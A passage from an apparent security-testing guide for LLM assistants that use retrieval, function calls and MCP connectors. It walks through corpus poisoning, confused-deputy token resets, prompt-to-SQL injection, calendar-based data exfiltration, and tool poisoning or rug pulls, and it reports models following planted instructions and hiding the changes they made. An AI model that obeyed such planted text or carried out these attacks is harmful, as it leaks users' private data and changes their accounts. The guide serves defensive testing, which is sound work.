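The retriever fails the test if it returns a chunk that the user is not allowed to see, even if the model declines to use it. According to OWASP AI Exchange, this is because the data has already left the trust boundary. The application has copied the text into a prompt for someone with no right to it. That prompt may go to an outside model provider and remain in logs that support staff can read. Only the model's behaviour now keeps the text from the user, who can keep rephrasing the question. The model may also reveal the information indirectly, for example by answering "yes" when asked whether a colleague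 earns more than a certain amount.

Data can also leak through a user who means no harm. The instructions in EchoLeak told the model to pick out the most sensitive item in its context, whatever the employee had asked about. That item could easily have been a chunk the employee was not allowed to read, even if the model had ignored the chunk in every test.

Correct access control would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the attack used Copilot's legitimate access to the files that the victim could open. Access control limits the loss to the files one person can open, but those may be most of the firm's files if every employee can open the shared drive.

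### Two tenants, a planted document and a deleted file

Suppose a software company sells a document assistant to accountancy firms, including Alder and Birch. Each firm is a tenant, a customer whose data the shared system must keep separate from other customers' data. The testers have an ordinary account at each firm and permission to attack one firm from the other.

They begin by uploading a file to Birch's store that contains an invented sentence about "Project Kestrel" and its budget. Using Birch's account, they query the index for the project and get back the chunk containing that sentence. This confirms that the file is in the index, so an empty result for Alder can't be explained by a missing file. They then send the same query with Alder's credentials. If the chunk comes back, the separation between tenants has failed, even if the assistant tells Alder's user that it has no information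 on the project.

The testers next check how the server decides which tenant a request comes from. If the user's browser supplies a tenant number in the request, they change Alder's number to Birch's and resend it. The server should take the tenant from the login and ignore the number in the request.

For the planted document, the testers use a route that an outsider would have. Alder's clients can email paperwork to an address whose contents the assistant indexes. Posing as a client, a tester sends a note stating that Alder's invoices are payable within 90 days, when the true term is 30. Another tester, logged in as an Alder employee, asks ten realistic questions about invoices and records both the retrieved chunks and the answers. In this example the search returns the note for six of the ten questions, and the assistant repeats the false term in three of those six:

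share of answers affected = share of questions that retrieve the note × share of those where the answer changes = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

Alder could lower the first factor by keeping clients' paperwork out of searches about its own policies. It could lower the second by showing the source next to each answer, but this helps only if the employee looks at the source and notices that the payment terms come from a client.

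Finally, the testers delete the Kestrel file from Birch's store and repeat the earlier query with Birch's account, once immediately and once after the index should have updated. They also ask the assistant the original question again, in case the application has saved the old answer. If the chunk is still there the next day, Birch will have trouble complying when a client asks it to erase their records. The testers repeat these steps with a file they restrict instead of delete, because an application may process deletions promptly but miss permission changes.

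### Planted facts

Alder's false payment term contained no instruction, so a prompt-injection classifier would have had nothing to detect. Researchers call this kind of attack corpus poisoning (the corpus is the collection of documents). *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed how well it could work under laboratory conditions.

The attacker in their study picks a question and a false answer, such as "Tim Cook" for the chief executive of OpenAI. A poisoned text has to meet two conditions. The search must return it for that question, and the model must give the false answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues built each text from two parts:

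poisoned text = part that attracts the search + part that states the false answer.

The researchers had GPT-4 write the second part, a passage of about 30 words that supported the false answer. This took around two attempts on average. When the attacker knew nothing about the retriever, the first part was the question itself, since no other text would match the question more closely. When the attacker had a copy of the retriever, the researchers adjusted the words of the first part to raise the similarity score.

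The researchers inserted five such texts per question into three public collections of between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts and tested 100 questions on each. When the model was Google's PaLM 2 and the attacker had no knowledge of the retriever, the attack succeeded on 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. On the first collection, the success rate fell from 97% to 69% when the planted texts contained only the false passage, and to 3% when they contained only the question, although the search always returned the question-only texts.

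The size of the collection, 2.7 million texts, matters less than it seems, because the system passed only five texts to the model for each question and the attacker had planted five. In most cases the model therefore saw little besides poisoned text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) makes this criticism and notes that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved texts include more poisoned ones than ones with the correct answer. A company's index may hold several documents that give the right payment term, and an attacker with one note would have to compete with them. On an obscure subject with no other documents, one note could be enough.

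The study also used a simple pipeline. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, a preprint, examined what happens when the application splits documents into chunks and re-ranks them, as most real systems do. They measured how much of a poisoned document's similarity to the question survives the splitting:

retention = highest score of any chunk ÷ score of the whole document.

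The researchers estimated that a chunk needs a retention of about 0.70 to get past the re-ranker reliably. With chunks of size 128, the smallest they tried, PoisonedRAG's median retention was 0.319, and all 100 documents fell below the threshold. They then designed an attack in which every chunk makes sense on its own, matches the question and contains the false answer. Its median retention was 0.807, and only 7% of its documents fell below the threshold.

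The first of those figures doesn't show that small chunks are a defence, because a poisoned text as short as the ones Zou and colleagues wrote may fit inside a single chunk and so be unharmed by splitting. The main version of the improved attack also assumes that the attacker has models of the same type as the victim's, and retention measures whether the text survives in the search, not how it affects the answer. Still, the EchoLeak email had already used the same principle in 2025, without optimisation, by repeating the full instructions under every heading. A poisoning test therefore has to run on the production pipeline, with its real chunk size and re-ranker, because a test on a simplified copy could overstate or understate the risk.

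Researchers also disagree about filtering. One proposed defence measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text, and rejects documents that score too high. Zou and colleagues found this insufficient against their attack, PoisonedRAG, but *SilentRetrieval* (2026) describes PoisonedRAG's texts as highly vulnerable to such a filter. The difference may lie in the version of the attack, since adjusting words to make a retriever select a text tends to produce odd wording, whereas a question followed by a fluent passage reads normally. A perplexity filter would not help against a false sentence written in plain English, such as the one about Alder's invoices.

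### McKinsey's Lilli

An attacker who can reach the database behind an assistant doesn't need to deceive the search or the model. In March 2026 the security start-up CodeWall announced that its automated attack agent had broken into Lilli's database. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started with only a domain name and found publicly accessible documentation for Lilli's programming interface. The documentation listed more than 200 endpoints (the addresses to which other programs send requests), 22 of which required no login.

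One of these saved employees' search queries in a database. Lilli's developers had used parameterised queries to protect against SQL injection through the values in each request, but the field names went straight into the database command, so an attacker could put SQL in a field name. The database's error messages repeated parts of the command, and after fifteen attempts the agent was receiving live data. CodeWall says it also found an insecure direct object reference, the flaw that exposed McHire's applicants, and used it to read individual employees' search histories.

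CodeWall claims that 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 3.68 million document chunks from the knowledge base were accessible. Someone who reads the chunks directly from the database bypasses the retriever and any permission checks it makes. Lilli's system prompts were in the same database as the search queries, and CodeWall says the agent could have changed them. D'Angelo explains in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that this made an ordinary flaw more serious, because when an application stores its prompts and retrieval settings as changeable data, anyone who can write to the database can alter the assistant's answers for every employee without changing its code.

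In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), McKinsey confirmed a vulnerability and said it had fixed the flaw within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (Kiledjian, 2026) points out that both companies' accounts can be true, because CodeWall mostly describes what its agent could have reached and McKinsey describes what anyone accessed. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of its totals, which may be row counts rather than records that the agent retrieved. The existence of a serious flaw is therefore well supported, but the only source for its scale is CodeWall, which was advertising its product.

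CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests had missed the problem for more than two years, and that a widely used free scanner missed it too. Price has an interest in saying so, and nobody has published the scope of those earlier tests. Kiledjian's technical explanation, that most testing tools try malicious values but don't change the field names, is plausible. A tester with access to the source code could search for every place where the application builds a database command and check what goes into it.

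Price and Kiledjian disagree on whether CodeWall had permission. Price considers McKinsey's public policy on reporting vulnerabilities explicit authorisation, while Kiledjian notes that nobody has confirmed it covered Lilli's live database. A commissioned tester should make sure the contract names the database.

For any retrieval assistant, that contract should also include the endpoints around the search. The testers call each one without a login and then with an ordinary employee's login. They check that the account the application uses to save searches cannot write to the table of system prompts. They also make a harmless change to a prompt in a test copy to see whether anyone gets an alert. CodeWall claims that such a change leaves no trace in the logs. Kiledjian replies that this depends on how the firm has set up its database auditing. The firm can check this with the same test.

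## An assistant that calls functions: account resets and database queries

An assistant that only retrieves documents can reveal the wrong file or repeat a false statement. If the assistant can also call functions, a message can change data, such as a delivery address or a password. Testers then have to check whether each function verifies who is making the request, and whether an attacker can cause harm by combining two functions that are each safe alone.

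### Who executes a function call

The developer gives the model a list of functions, describing what each one does and which arguments it takes. When a customer asks about a parcel, the model only writes a request for an order lookup, and the application's code runs the lookup.

The code can run the lookup under the customer's own login, so that the order system returns only what that customer may see. It can also use a service account, which belongs to the application and usually has access to every customer's orders because the assistant serves all customers. The order system then can't identify the customer behind a request, so any check has to happen before the request reaches it.

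A program is a "confused deputy" if someone with little authority can get it to use its own greater authority for them. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, built a test application called TicketOracle to study this. Its assistant answers questions about concerts using a single function that takes a web address and returns the page's contents. The same server runs an administrative interface that accepts connections only from the server itself, which blocks outsiders but not the assistant's code. An attacker who persuades the model to request an administrative address can therefore read user records or delete accounts without logging in. Testers call this server-side request forgery (SSRF).

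### Eve, Bob and the system prompt

Include Security's token-reset example uses a hypothetical support bot that can call one account-system function to reset a user's token, which might be a key for another service. The system prompt tells the model to reset a token only for its owner, but the account system makes no check of its own.

Eve logs in and asks the bot to reset Bob's token. The model refuses because she isn't Bob. She then writes that Bob asked for the reset and that she would like help with it. This time the model treats the request as Bob's, resets the token and shows Eve the new one.

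The application had correctly labelled both messages as coming from Eve, so giving the model more accurate login information would not have helped. The model received Eve's real name and her story in the same stream of text, and nothing forced it to give the name more weight. A developer could add a rule about requests made for other people, but Eve could try a different story.

Include Security's preferred fix is to remove the function and have the bot explain how users can reset the token themselves. If the bot must do the reset, the model should write only the action. The application then adds the user's own login credential in a request header that the model cannot access, and the account system uses that header to decide whose token to reset. In the post's sample request, the part the model controls has no field for a user's name. If Eve repeats her story, the model may still request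 a reset, but she can reset only her own token.

The repaired design also has the application ask the user to confirm before the reset goes through, because authorization can't stop a reset that the user is allowed to make but doesn't want. Suppose Bob asks the assistant to summarise a message in which Eve has hidden an instruction to reset his token. The account system would accept the resulting request because it carries Bob's credential, but the confirmation step lets Bob refuse it.

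Functions that only read data need the same authorization. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a real shop chatbot, reported by Sumit Shah in November 2025, that looked up orders by number without checking who owned them. It gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses, sometimes for several orders at once. The order numbers consisted of a fixed prefix and six digits, so there were at most a million to try, and the chatbot did not limit how many someone could request. This flaw, an insecure direct object reference, also exposed McHire's applicants, but here an attacker could exploit it through plain requests to the chatbot.

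### Testing each function

The tester first needs to compile a complete list from the code of the functions the model can call. Asking the model is less reliable because it may omit some functions or invent others. The list should include functions from third-party plugins, which also need their own tests.

The next step is to mark each function as reading data or changing it. A function's name can be misleading, so the tester has to check what the receiving system does with each request. TicketOracle's function could delete a user by fetching a certain address on the administrative interface, though a developer would probably list it as reading because it only fetches pages.

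For a shop's assistant, the list and the first few attacks might look like this:

| Function | Reads or changes | Call to send without the model | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Reads | The tester's login with another customer's order number | Refusal |
| Change a delivery address | Changes | The tester's login with another customer's order number | Refusal, and the address stays the same |
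| Reset an account token | Changes | The tester's login with an added field naming another customer | Refusal, or a reset of the tester's own token |
| Issue a refund | Changes | A refund larger than the price, then the same valid refund twice | Refusal of the first, and only one payment for the second |
| Fetch a product page | Depends on the page | The address of an internal administrative page | Refusal before any request leaves the server |

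Before attacking a function, the tester should confirm that it works normally. OWASP AI Exchange recommends this because otherwise the tester can't tell a control that never worked from one that failed under attack. The tester could also mistake a broken function for a working control. If token resets are broken for everyone, a refusal to reset Bob's token doesn't show that the account system checked anything.

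#### Calls without the model

The tester then sends the calls in the table straight to the gateway, the layer that receives function calls and decides whether to run them. This usually requires the client's help, because the model's output and the function call both stay on the server and a tester can't edit the call in a browser as Donald edited Eurostar's messages. The client can open the gateway to the testers or write a small program that passes their calls to the same code. A tester who has only the chat window must go through the model to reach the functions.

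The TicketOracle results show how much such a tester could miss. In April 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried four direct attacks on the unprotected application, ten times on each of seven models. Llama 3.3 70B carried out all 40 attempts, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 carried out none. The function was equally unsafe with every model because it would fetch any address it received. A tester working through the chat with GPT-5.2 might have reported no problem, and the firm would have become vulnerable if it later switched to a cheaper model. One direct call to the function with an internal address would have revealed the flaw regardless of the model.

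Reading data and changing data also need separate tests. With GPT-oss 120B, the attack that tried to read user records failed all ten times, but the one that deleted a user succeeded all ten times.

In another attack, the administrative page returned an empty response, so the assistant's answer could not show whether the deletion had happened, and the researchers had to check the server's log. A tester should likewise inspect the database or logs after every attempt to change something, because an assistant may report a refusal after the change has gone through, or report success when nothing happened.

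When tampering with arguments, the tester substitutes someone else's order number and also tries negative amounts, missing values, text where the function expects a number, and extra fields that the developer never meant to accept. The model would seldom write such calls in ordinary use, so the developer may not have planned for them.

The tester repeats the calls for each user role. For example, a shop might have four roles: visitors who haven't logged in, customers, support agents and administrators. With the five functions in the table, that makes 20 combinations, which a script can run quickly once the client has written down which ones should succeed. This catches a common shortcut, in which the developer gives the model the same functions for every user and relies on the system prompt to stop customers from using the staff ones.

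#### Calls through the model

Once the gateway blocks everything it should, the remaining tests cover actions the user is allowed to take but didn't intend. Testers usually run these by planting an instruction in something the model will read.

The researchers had added rules to TicketOracle's system prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. These rules stopped every direct attack on all seven models. For the indirect attack, a concert review contained a planted claim that the list now included an administrative address. When an ordinary user asked about the concert, Llama 3.3 fetched that address in all ten attempts and passed on other people's details. The other six models did not.

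Without the rules, the planted review had worked on Llama only six times out of ten. The researchers added text to the review specifically to get around the rules, so the difference doesn't show that the rules made the model less safe. The ten attempts were also in one conversation, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones. The result does show that a rule in the prompt can stop every direct attack in a test and still fail against an instruction in retrieved text.

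Finally, the tester checks that confirmation happens outside the model. They send a state-changing call without confirmation and check that the server holds it. They then approve one action and try to reuse the approval with different arguments, for instance by approving a refund of £5 and sending a call for £500. The confirmation box should take its details from the call. If the model writes the description, an attacker who controls the model can make the box show £5 when the call is for £500.

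Even when a confirmation step works, users may approve the wrong action. OWASP AI Exchange suggests testing whether urgent wording, confusion or approval fatigue leads users to approve something they would normally refuse. If an assistant asks for approval before every lookup, users will probably start clicking without reading, so it's better to ask only before actions that matter.

### When the function runs any database query

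An order lookup accepts one number, which the gateway can check. Some developers instead give the model a function that runs any database query the model writes, so that people can ask questions nobody planned for. The argument is then a whole SQL command, which is much harder to check.

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), Pedro, Carreira and colleagues studied this design in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building LLM applications. They built a job-listings site with a chatbot. LangChain sent the model each question with the database's layout, and the model wrote a query. LangChain ran the query and returned the results to the model, which wrote the answer. The database connection could read and change every table, so the model was the only safeguard.

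Parameterised queries, the usual protection against SQL injection, are not enough here because the model writes the structure of the command itself. The attacker doesn't need to know SQL. With LangChain's standard prompt and GPT-3.5, the researchers changed someone else's phone number and copied the table of users by asking in plain English. They also deleted a table by typing the SQL command. Each attack worked in all 30 runs.

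The researchers then added rules to the prompt. One forbade any change to the data, and the model refused a simple request to ignore it. They got past this rule by including a fabricated record in which the model had already carried out the same command. Another limited the model to returning the current user's data, and the application supplied that user's number. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query for rows belonging to both users at once, which returned nothing. When user 1 claimed to be user 2, the same trick Eve used, the model gave the address.

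An attacker could also plant the instruction in a job advert. LangChain offered one kind of chatbot that ran a single query per question and another that could run several. When an ordinary user asked the second kind about the listings, it read the advert, changed a victim's email address to the attacker's, and answered the question without mentioning the change. The attacker could then take over the account through a password reset.

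The study covered seven models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Two of them, Guanaco and Tulu, were too unreliable to run the chatbot that makes several queries. GPT-4 resisted the attacks best, and the attack through the job advert failed on it. The later conference version, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), reports that this attack worked on GPT-4 as well.

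#### Five existing applications

For the conference version, the researchers also installed five open-source applications on their own machines and hired two security analysts to attack them. Each analyst had up to three hours per application. The researchers also trained a small model to write attack prompts and allowed it at most 40 attempts at each attack. There were 23 applicable combinations of application, model and attack.

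| Model in the application | Combinations | Analysts succeeded | Automated tool succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 12 | 12 | 2 |

The tool did almost as well as the analysts against the weaker model but missed most of what they found against the stronger one. A firm that tested its GPT-4 application with only the tool could have received a nearly clean report, even though a person could break into the application in an afternoon. The tool was small and had little training data, so a better one might narrow the gap.

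The application's design mattered too. Code in Dataherald, one of the five, blocked commands that change data, and Na2SQL ran exactly one query per question. The attack that needed a second query to change an email address was therefore impossible on either, whichever model they used.

#### What has changed since

These results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of models. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on the newer models in their study without success, and found that telling a model to ignore its instructions no longer worked reliably. But they didn't try to improve the prompts, and their main experiments involved web addresses rather than SQL. Testers therefore can't assume that the old success rates apply to a current application, or that new prompts would fail because the old ones did.

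In the magazine article *Words Become SQL* (2025), Pedro and colleagues say that public reports of customer databases destroyed this way remain rare. They suggest this is because firms seldom disclose such attacks and the technology is still new. They also point to entries in public vulnerability catalogues, including cases where attackers got past the read-only restrictions on database tools. They still advise putting controls outside the model.

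The simplest control is to give the chatbot a database account that can only read. This stops deletions and changes, but ordinary permissions apply to a whole table, so a user who can read their own row can still read everyone else's. The researchers' solution was to have the application rewrite each query before running it:

result = the model's query applied only to the rows that belong to the logged-in user.

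If user 5 gets the model to request every email address, the database first selects user 5's row and then returns only the email address in that row. The user number comes from the login, as in the repaired token reset, so the model cannot change it. Some databases, including PostgreSQL, can enforce a rule like this themselves.

The tester can check such a control without the model by logging in as one user and submitting queries for another user's rows. A program that rewrites queries has to recognise every way a query can refer to a table, so the tester should try nested queries, joined tables and renamed tables. The tester also tries to write to the database through the account that should be read-only.

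Rewriting does not stop planted instructions, which can be in rows the user is entitled to read. To catch these, Pedro and colleagues used a second model to inspect query results before the first model saw them. It detected 99.55% of 1,120 malicious prompts, missing about five. They acknowledge that attackers could also target the second model and regard it as only a partial defence. A tester should therefore write attacks specifically for the second model instead of relying on the published figure.

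### Testing functions in pairs

An attacker can steal data even when authorization works correctly for every function. In January 2026, the security firm Miggo disclosed a flaw of this kind in Google's assistant Gemini, which can read a user's calendar and create events in it. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) quotes Miggo's explanation that anyone who could influence an event's fields could plant instructions for the model in them.

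The attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. Nothing happened until the victim asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule, which caused it to read the invitation. Following the instructions, Gemini summarised the victim's meetings for a particular day, including private ones, and wrote the summary into the description of a new event. It then gave the victim a harmless answer. According to The Hacker News, the attacker could see the new event in many companies' calendar configurations. Google has since fixed the flaw.

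The victim was allowed to read their own meetings and to create an event, so a gateway that checked each call against the victim's login would have approved both. A tester who examined the two functions separately would also have passed them. The leak happened because one function read private data and the other wrote it where an outsider could see it.

The second function can leak data even if it isn't designed to send messages. The Hacker News also reports that the security firm Praetorian got assistants to write their system prompts, in encoded form, into form fields. Praetorian warns that any field, log, database entry or file that a model can write to could carry data out, even if the chat window is tightly controlled. A list of functions that "send" data would leave out most of these.

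The tester can therefore add two columns to the earlier list, one for whether a function reads private data and one for who can see what it writes. The number of pairs to check is

pairs = functions that read private data × functions that write where someone else can look.

An assistant with four functions of the first kind and three of the second has 12 pairs to test. A tester can check these by hand, but agents that make long chains of calls have many more combinations. A function that does both, such as one that copies a private file to a shared folder, also needs to be tested on its own.

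The tester can begin testing the calendar without the model. They create an event using an employee's login, with the settings the assistant would use, and check from an outside account whether its description is visible. The test has to use the client's own sharing settings because the Gemini attack depended on such settings. If the outsider can read the description, the tester puts an invented phrase in a private meeting, sends the employee an invitation containing instructions for the assistant, and asks the assistant about the day's schedule. They then search for the phrase from the outside account.

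A confirmation box that showed the new event's full description could have let the employee stop this attack. The employee had only asked what was on their calendar, so they would have had good reason to refuse a new event. A box that showed only the title and time would have hidden the stolen summary, so the tester should check which fields it displays.

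## An assistant with third-party plugins and connectors: from ChatGPT plugins to MCP

When a firm writes its own functions, its testers can read the code and the firm can fix it. A plugin or connector is a packaged link to an outside service, and another company often writes and runs it. The assessment then has to cover the text that company supplies to the model, code the firm can't inspect, the plugin's access to users' accounts, and changes the company makes after the firm approves the plugin.

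### What the third party supplies

In 2023 the travel site Kayak offered a flight-search plugin for ChatGPT. Kayak supplied a manifest, a short file containing the plugin's name, a description for users and a description for the model. A second file listed the plugin's functions and their arguments. When a user enabled the plugin, ChatGPT added the description for the model and the list of functions to the model's input. The model used this text to decide when to call the plugin and what to send. Each call went to Kayak's server, which returned more text for the model.

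The model needs a tool's description to use the tool, but a third party writes that description, and it enters the model's context alongside the developer's instructions. Users may never see it, because the manifest has a separate description for them.

Testers can record what goes to an outside server and what comes back, but not what the server does with the data. If a plugin needs access to a user's account on another service, the user usually grants it through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use an account without knowing the password. The program receives a token that works until it expires or someone revokes it, even if the plugin's behaviour changes.

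### The ChatGPT plugin study

In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) proposed an early model for assessing such a system. They assumed that users, plugins and the platform could not trust one another. They listed the attacks possible between users and plugins, between plugins and the platform, and between one plugin and another, and grouped them by the attacker's goal. To check the list, they reviewed the manifests and specifications of 268 plugins in OpenAI's store, installed the suspicious ones and revised the list as they went.

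They counted 35 plugins that could harvest user data, 27 that could help someone hijack an account and six that could take over a ChatGPT session. The counts include any plugin capable of these things, whether or not it was malicious. For example, one plugin turned conversations into PDF files, so it had to receive the conversation, including any passwords in it. Another asked users for the password or private key to their own servers so that it could manage those servers.

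The description of AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product listings, included an instruction for ChatGPT always to reply in English. The researchers enabled the plugin and wrote to ChatGPT in Urdu without using it. ChatGPT normally answers in the user's language, but it replied in English for the rest of the session. The effect was harmless, but a hostile instruction in a plugin's description could have affected the session in the same way. A tester who examined only calls to AMZPRO would have missed the effect because ChatGPT never called the plugin.

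OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform, but Iqbal and colleagues answered that the issues put users, plugins and the platform at risk. At least one plugin vendor had already reported its problem to OpenAI, which alone could fix it. A test report on a connector should therefore record who can fix each problem as well as who it harms.

A firm that only installs plugins doesn't need the whole list. Some attacks in the study, such as the platform copying a plugin's data, matter mainly to companies that publish plugins.

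OpenAI has since replaced plugins with a similar feature called Actions. The researchers recommended that platforms isolate plugins from one another and host the plugins' code themselves so that they could review every update.

### Tests for MCP servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced in late 2024, is an open protocol through which LLM applications discover and call tools on separate servers. The application contains an MCP client, which retrieves the names, descriptions and arguments of each server's tools. The client adds these to the model's input, often after the user approves them. When the model outputs a tool call, the client sends it to the server. The server's operator can change the server's code at any time, including after the user's approval.

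For most of the following tests, the testers need their own MCP server, since they can't ask a real vendor to behave maliciously. They connect it to a test copy of the firm's assistant alongside the servers the firm uses.

#### Hidden instructions in a tool description

Researchers call this attack tool poisoning. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes tool descriptions with instructions to prefer one tool over competing tools, and descriptions that change the arguments the model writes.

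The person approving a tool may be unable to see the instruction. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested whether text written in invisible characters was missing from the approval screen but still present in what the client passes to the model. Testers can make the same comparison by capturing the server's raw list of tools and checking it against the screen, character by character. One run is enough because the result doesn't depend on a model.

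Testers then check whether the model obeys a planted instruction, which takes repeated attempts. Attack text written for other routes is unreliable for testing tool descriptions. *MCPTox* (2025) found that attacks designed for a tool's output succeeded far less often when the researchers moved them into its description. The model reads the description before it calls any tool, so a successful attack usually presents the harmful action as a required step in using the tool. Testers therefore learn little when a stock prompt pasted into a description has no effect.

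*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) describes four such attacks, of increasing sophistication, against MCP clients. In the simplest, the attacker claims in the tool's description that the tool won't work unless the model first reads a private file. A tester can reproduce this safely with a dummy file containing an invented phrase, then check the server's log to see whether the phrase arrived.

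#### A tool that changes after approval

A developer can offer a harmless tool, wait for approval and then alter it, an attack known as a "rug pull". The Unicode study reproduced one on a reference server with a tool that lists files. Within one session, the server sent a harmless description on the client's first request and an altered one on the second, and nothing in the protocol signalled the change.

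The client therefore has to detect changes itself, for example by saving a fingerprint of each approved definition and comparing it with every new copy. To test this, testers get their own tool approved, change its description and request the tool list again. The client should block the tool until someone approves the new version. The testers then repeat the test, leaving the description unchanged but adding an argument such as "background notes", because the model may fill it with private information.

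Finally, they leave the definition unchanged and alter only what the server does with the data, which no fingerprint of the definition can reveal. If the firm runs the server, it can fix the software version and review each update. If the vendor runs it, the firm can only limit what data it sends to the server and which accounts the server can use.

Firms also must decide how often to recheck their connectors. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked the descriptions in MCP registries for 89 days and argues that prioritizing the servers whose descriptions change most leaves too much unchecked. Its author sells a scanning service but says in the paper that the recommendation doesn't depend on that service. For a firm with a dozen connectors, it is simpler to have the client check every definition for changes each time it connects.

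#### One server influencing calls to another

An assistant normally gives the model the descriptions from all its servers at once, so text from one server can affect how the model uses another. AMZPRO showed that the tool supplying the text doesn't even have to be called. Each server could influence each of the others, so for *n* servers

ordered pairs to consider = *n* × (*n* − 1).

Five servers give 20 ordered pairs. Testers can reduce the work by starting with pairs in which an outsider controls the first server and the second can send data or change something.

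Suppose the assistant already has an email connector. The testers run ten ordinary requests, none about the weather, and record every call to the email connector. They then connect a weather server whose description contains a false rule about copying outgoing mail to another address, and run the same requests again. If a new recipient appears in the calls, the weather server has influenced the email connector. The gateway test from the account-reset case wouldn't catch this by itself, because the user is allowed to email anyone.

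*MCPXKIT* (2025) also describes malicious tools that copy the name of a genuine one and claim that the original is out of date. ChatGPT plugins had a similar problem, though without proven malice. When Iqbal and colleagues enabled shopping plugins from the retailer Tira and a third party, Jio, ChatGPT sent requests to Jio even when the user had specified Tira. To test an MCP client, the testers offer a tool with the same name as one the firm uses and check which server receives the call. The approval screen should also show the server's name so that the user can tell the tools apart.

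#### Excessive permissions

The testers compare what each token allows with what the connector needs. If a connector only reads a calendar but its token also allows sending email, they use the token to send a message directly. If the message goes through, the permission is excessive even though no current tool uses it, because an updated connector or someone who stole the token could use it.

Each token should also work on only one server. The protocol's July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), requires a server to check that a token was issued for it. Testers can present a token meant for the calendar server to the document server, which should refuse it. If the document server accepts the token, whoever runs the calendar server may be able to read the user's documents.

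Some MCP servers are proxies that pass requests on to another company's service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that such a proxy can become a confused deputy. The proxy may use one fixed identity with the outside service for all its clients. Once a user has approved that identity, a cookie in their browser can cause the service to skip the consent screen, even when the next request comes from an attacker's client. To check for this, testers approve access with one client, register a second, and start a request from the second client in the same browser. A consent screen naming the second client should appear before that client receives any access.

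#### Ordinary flaws in the server

An MCP server is also an ordinary program, with the same kinds of faults as other software. *MCPXKIT* lists command injection, in which the server builds a system command from an argument without checking it. Testers can send bad arguments directly to the server, as in the gateway test.

*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) provides a way to measure whether repairs help. The researchers built servers with common mistakes, such as accepting any value for a dangerous argument and keeping incomplete logs. They also built hardened versions, with lists of permitted values and checks on the server, and compared them:

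reduction = attack success rate before hardening − attack success rate after hardening.

If an attack worked in 60 of 100 runs before a repair and in 15 of 100 afterwards, its success rate fell by 45 percentage points. The comparison is fair only if both sets of runs use the same attacks and model.

The hardened servers also logged the arguments of each call. If a log shows only that the assistant used the email tool, an investigator can't tell from it who received the message. The testers can check whether the logs are detailed enough by carrying out an attack and asking the firm's staff to reconstruct it from the logs alone.

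These server tests require the operator's permission, as do tests of a chatbot bought from a vendor. Without that permission, the firm can still test its own client but should record the server as untested.

### Function calling and MCP compared

In *Bridging AI and Software Security*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) tested whether connecting tools through MCP is safer than building them into the application with function calling. They used 3,250 attack scenarios on seven models and ran each scenario three times. They gave both versions equivalent finance and healthcare tools and kept the default settings, without extra security controls.

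Some attacks targeted the model through direct or indirect prompt injection. Others targeted the software around it, for instance by forging a call's arguments, altering the traffic between components or adding an unauthorised tool. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieved their harmful goal.

| Attacks | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73.5% | 62.59% |
| On the surrounding software | 87.98% | 57% |
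| On the model | 59% | 68.28% |

The researchers attribute the difference to where the tools run. With function calling, the tools shared a security context with the rest of the agent, so an attacker who got into one part could reach the others. MCP put the tools on separate servers, which made attacks on the software harder but also gave the model more outside text to read.

That explanation is plausible, but the figures don't measure how likely an attack on a firm's own application is to succeed. An attacker who alters traffic between components already has access inside the system that most outsiders lack. The default settings also left out checks that a careful developer would add. None of the attack types involved a vendor changing a tool after approval, so the lower overall rate for MCP doesn't cover one of the main risks of using other people's servers.

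The study also used a model, DeepSeek-R1, to judge whether attacks had succeeded. The researchers compared its verdicts with those of human experts on 300 cases and found strong agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. But DeepSeek-R1 had also helped to write the attacks, which may have affected its verdicts. For attacks meant to change data, the server's log is better evidence, as it was with TicketOracle.

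The paper's results for single-step attacks also conflict. One part reports success rates of 60% against MCP and 56% against function calling, while another reports 38.7% against MCP and 45.3% against function calling. The paper therefore doesn't establish which design resists these attacks better.

Its most striking result is that attacks with five steps succeeded in 91–96% of cases. The paper defines a chain in which each step runs only if the previous one succeeded:

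success of the chain = success of step 1 × success of step 2 × … × success of the last step.

Adding a step to a given chain therefore cannot raise its success rate. Yet in one function-calling setup, the reported rate rose from 35% for one step to 95% for five. The longer chains must have used more effective attacks or been scored differently, so the figures don't show that length itself makes an attack stronger. Testing combinations is still worthwhile because one flaw can let an attacker exploit another.

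The split between the two kinds of attack is more useful to a tester than the overall ranking. An application with built-in functions needs particular attention to forged calls, while one with MCP servers needs more attention to the text those servers supply. Both need both kinds of test, especially since many MCP clients present their tools to the model through function calling.

### ZombieAgent

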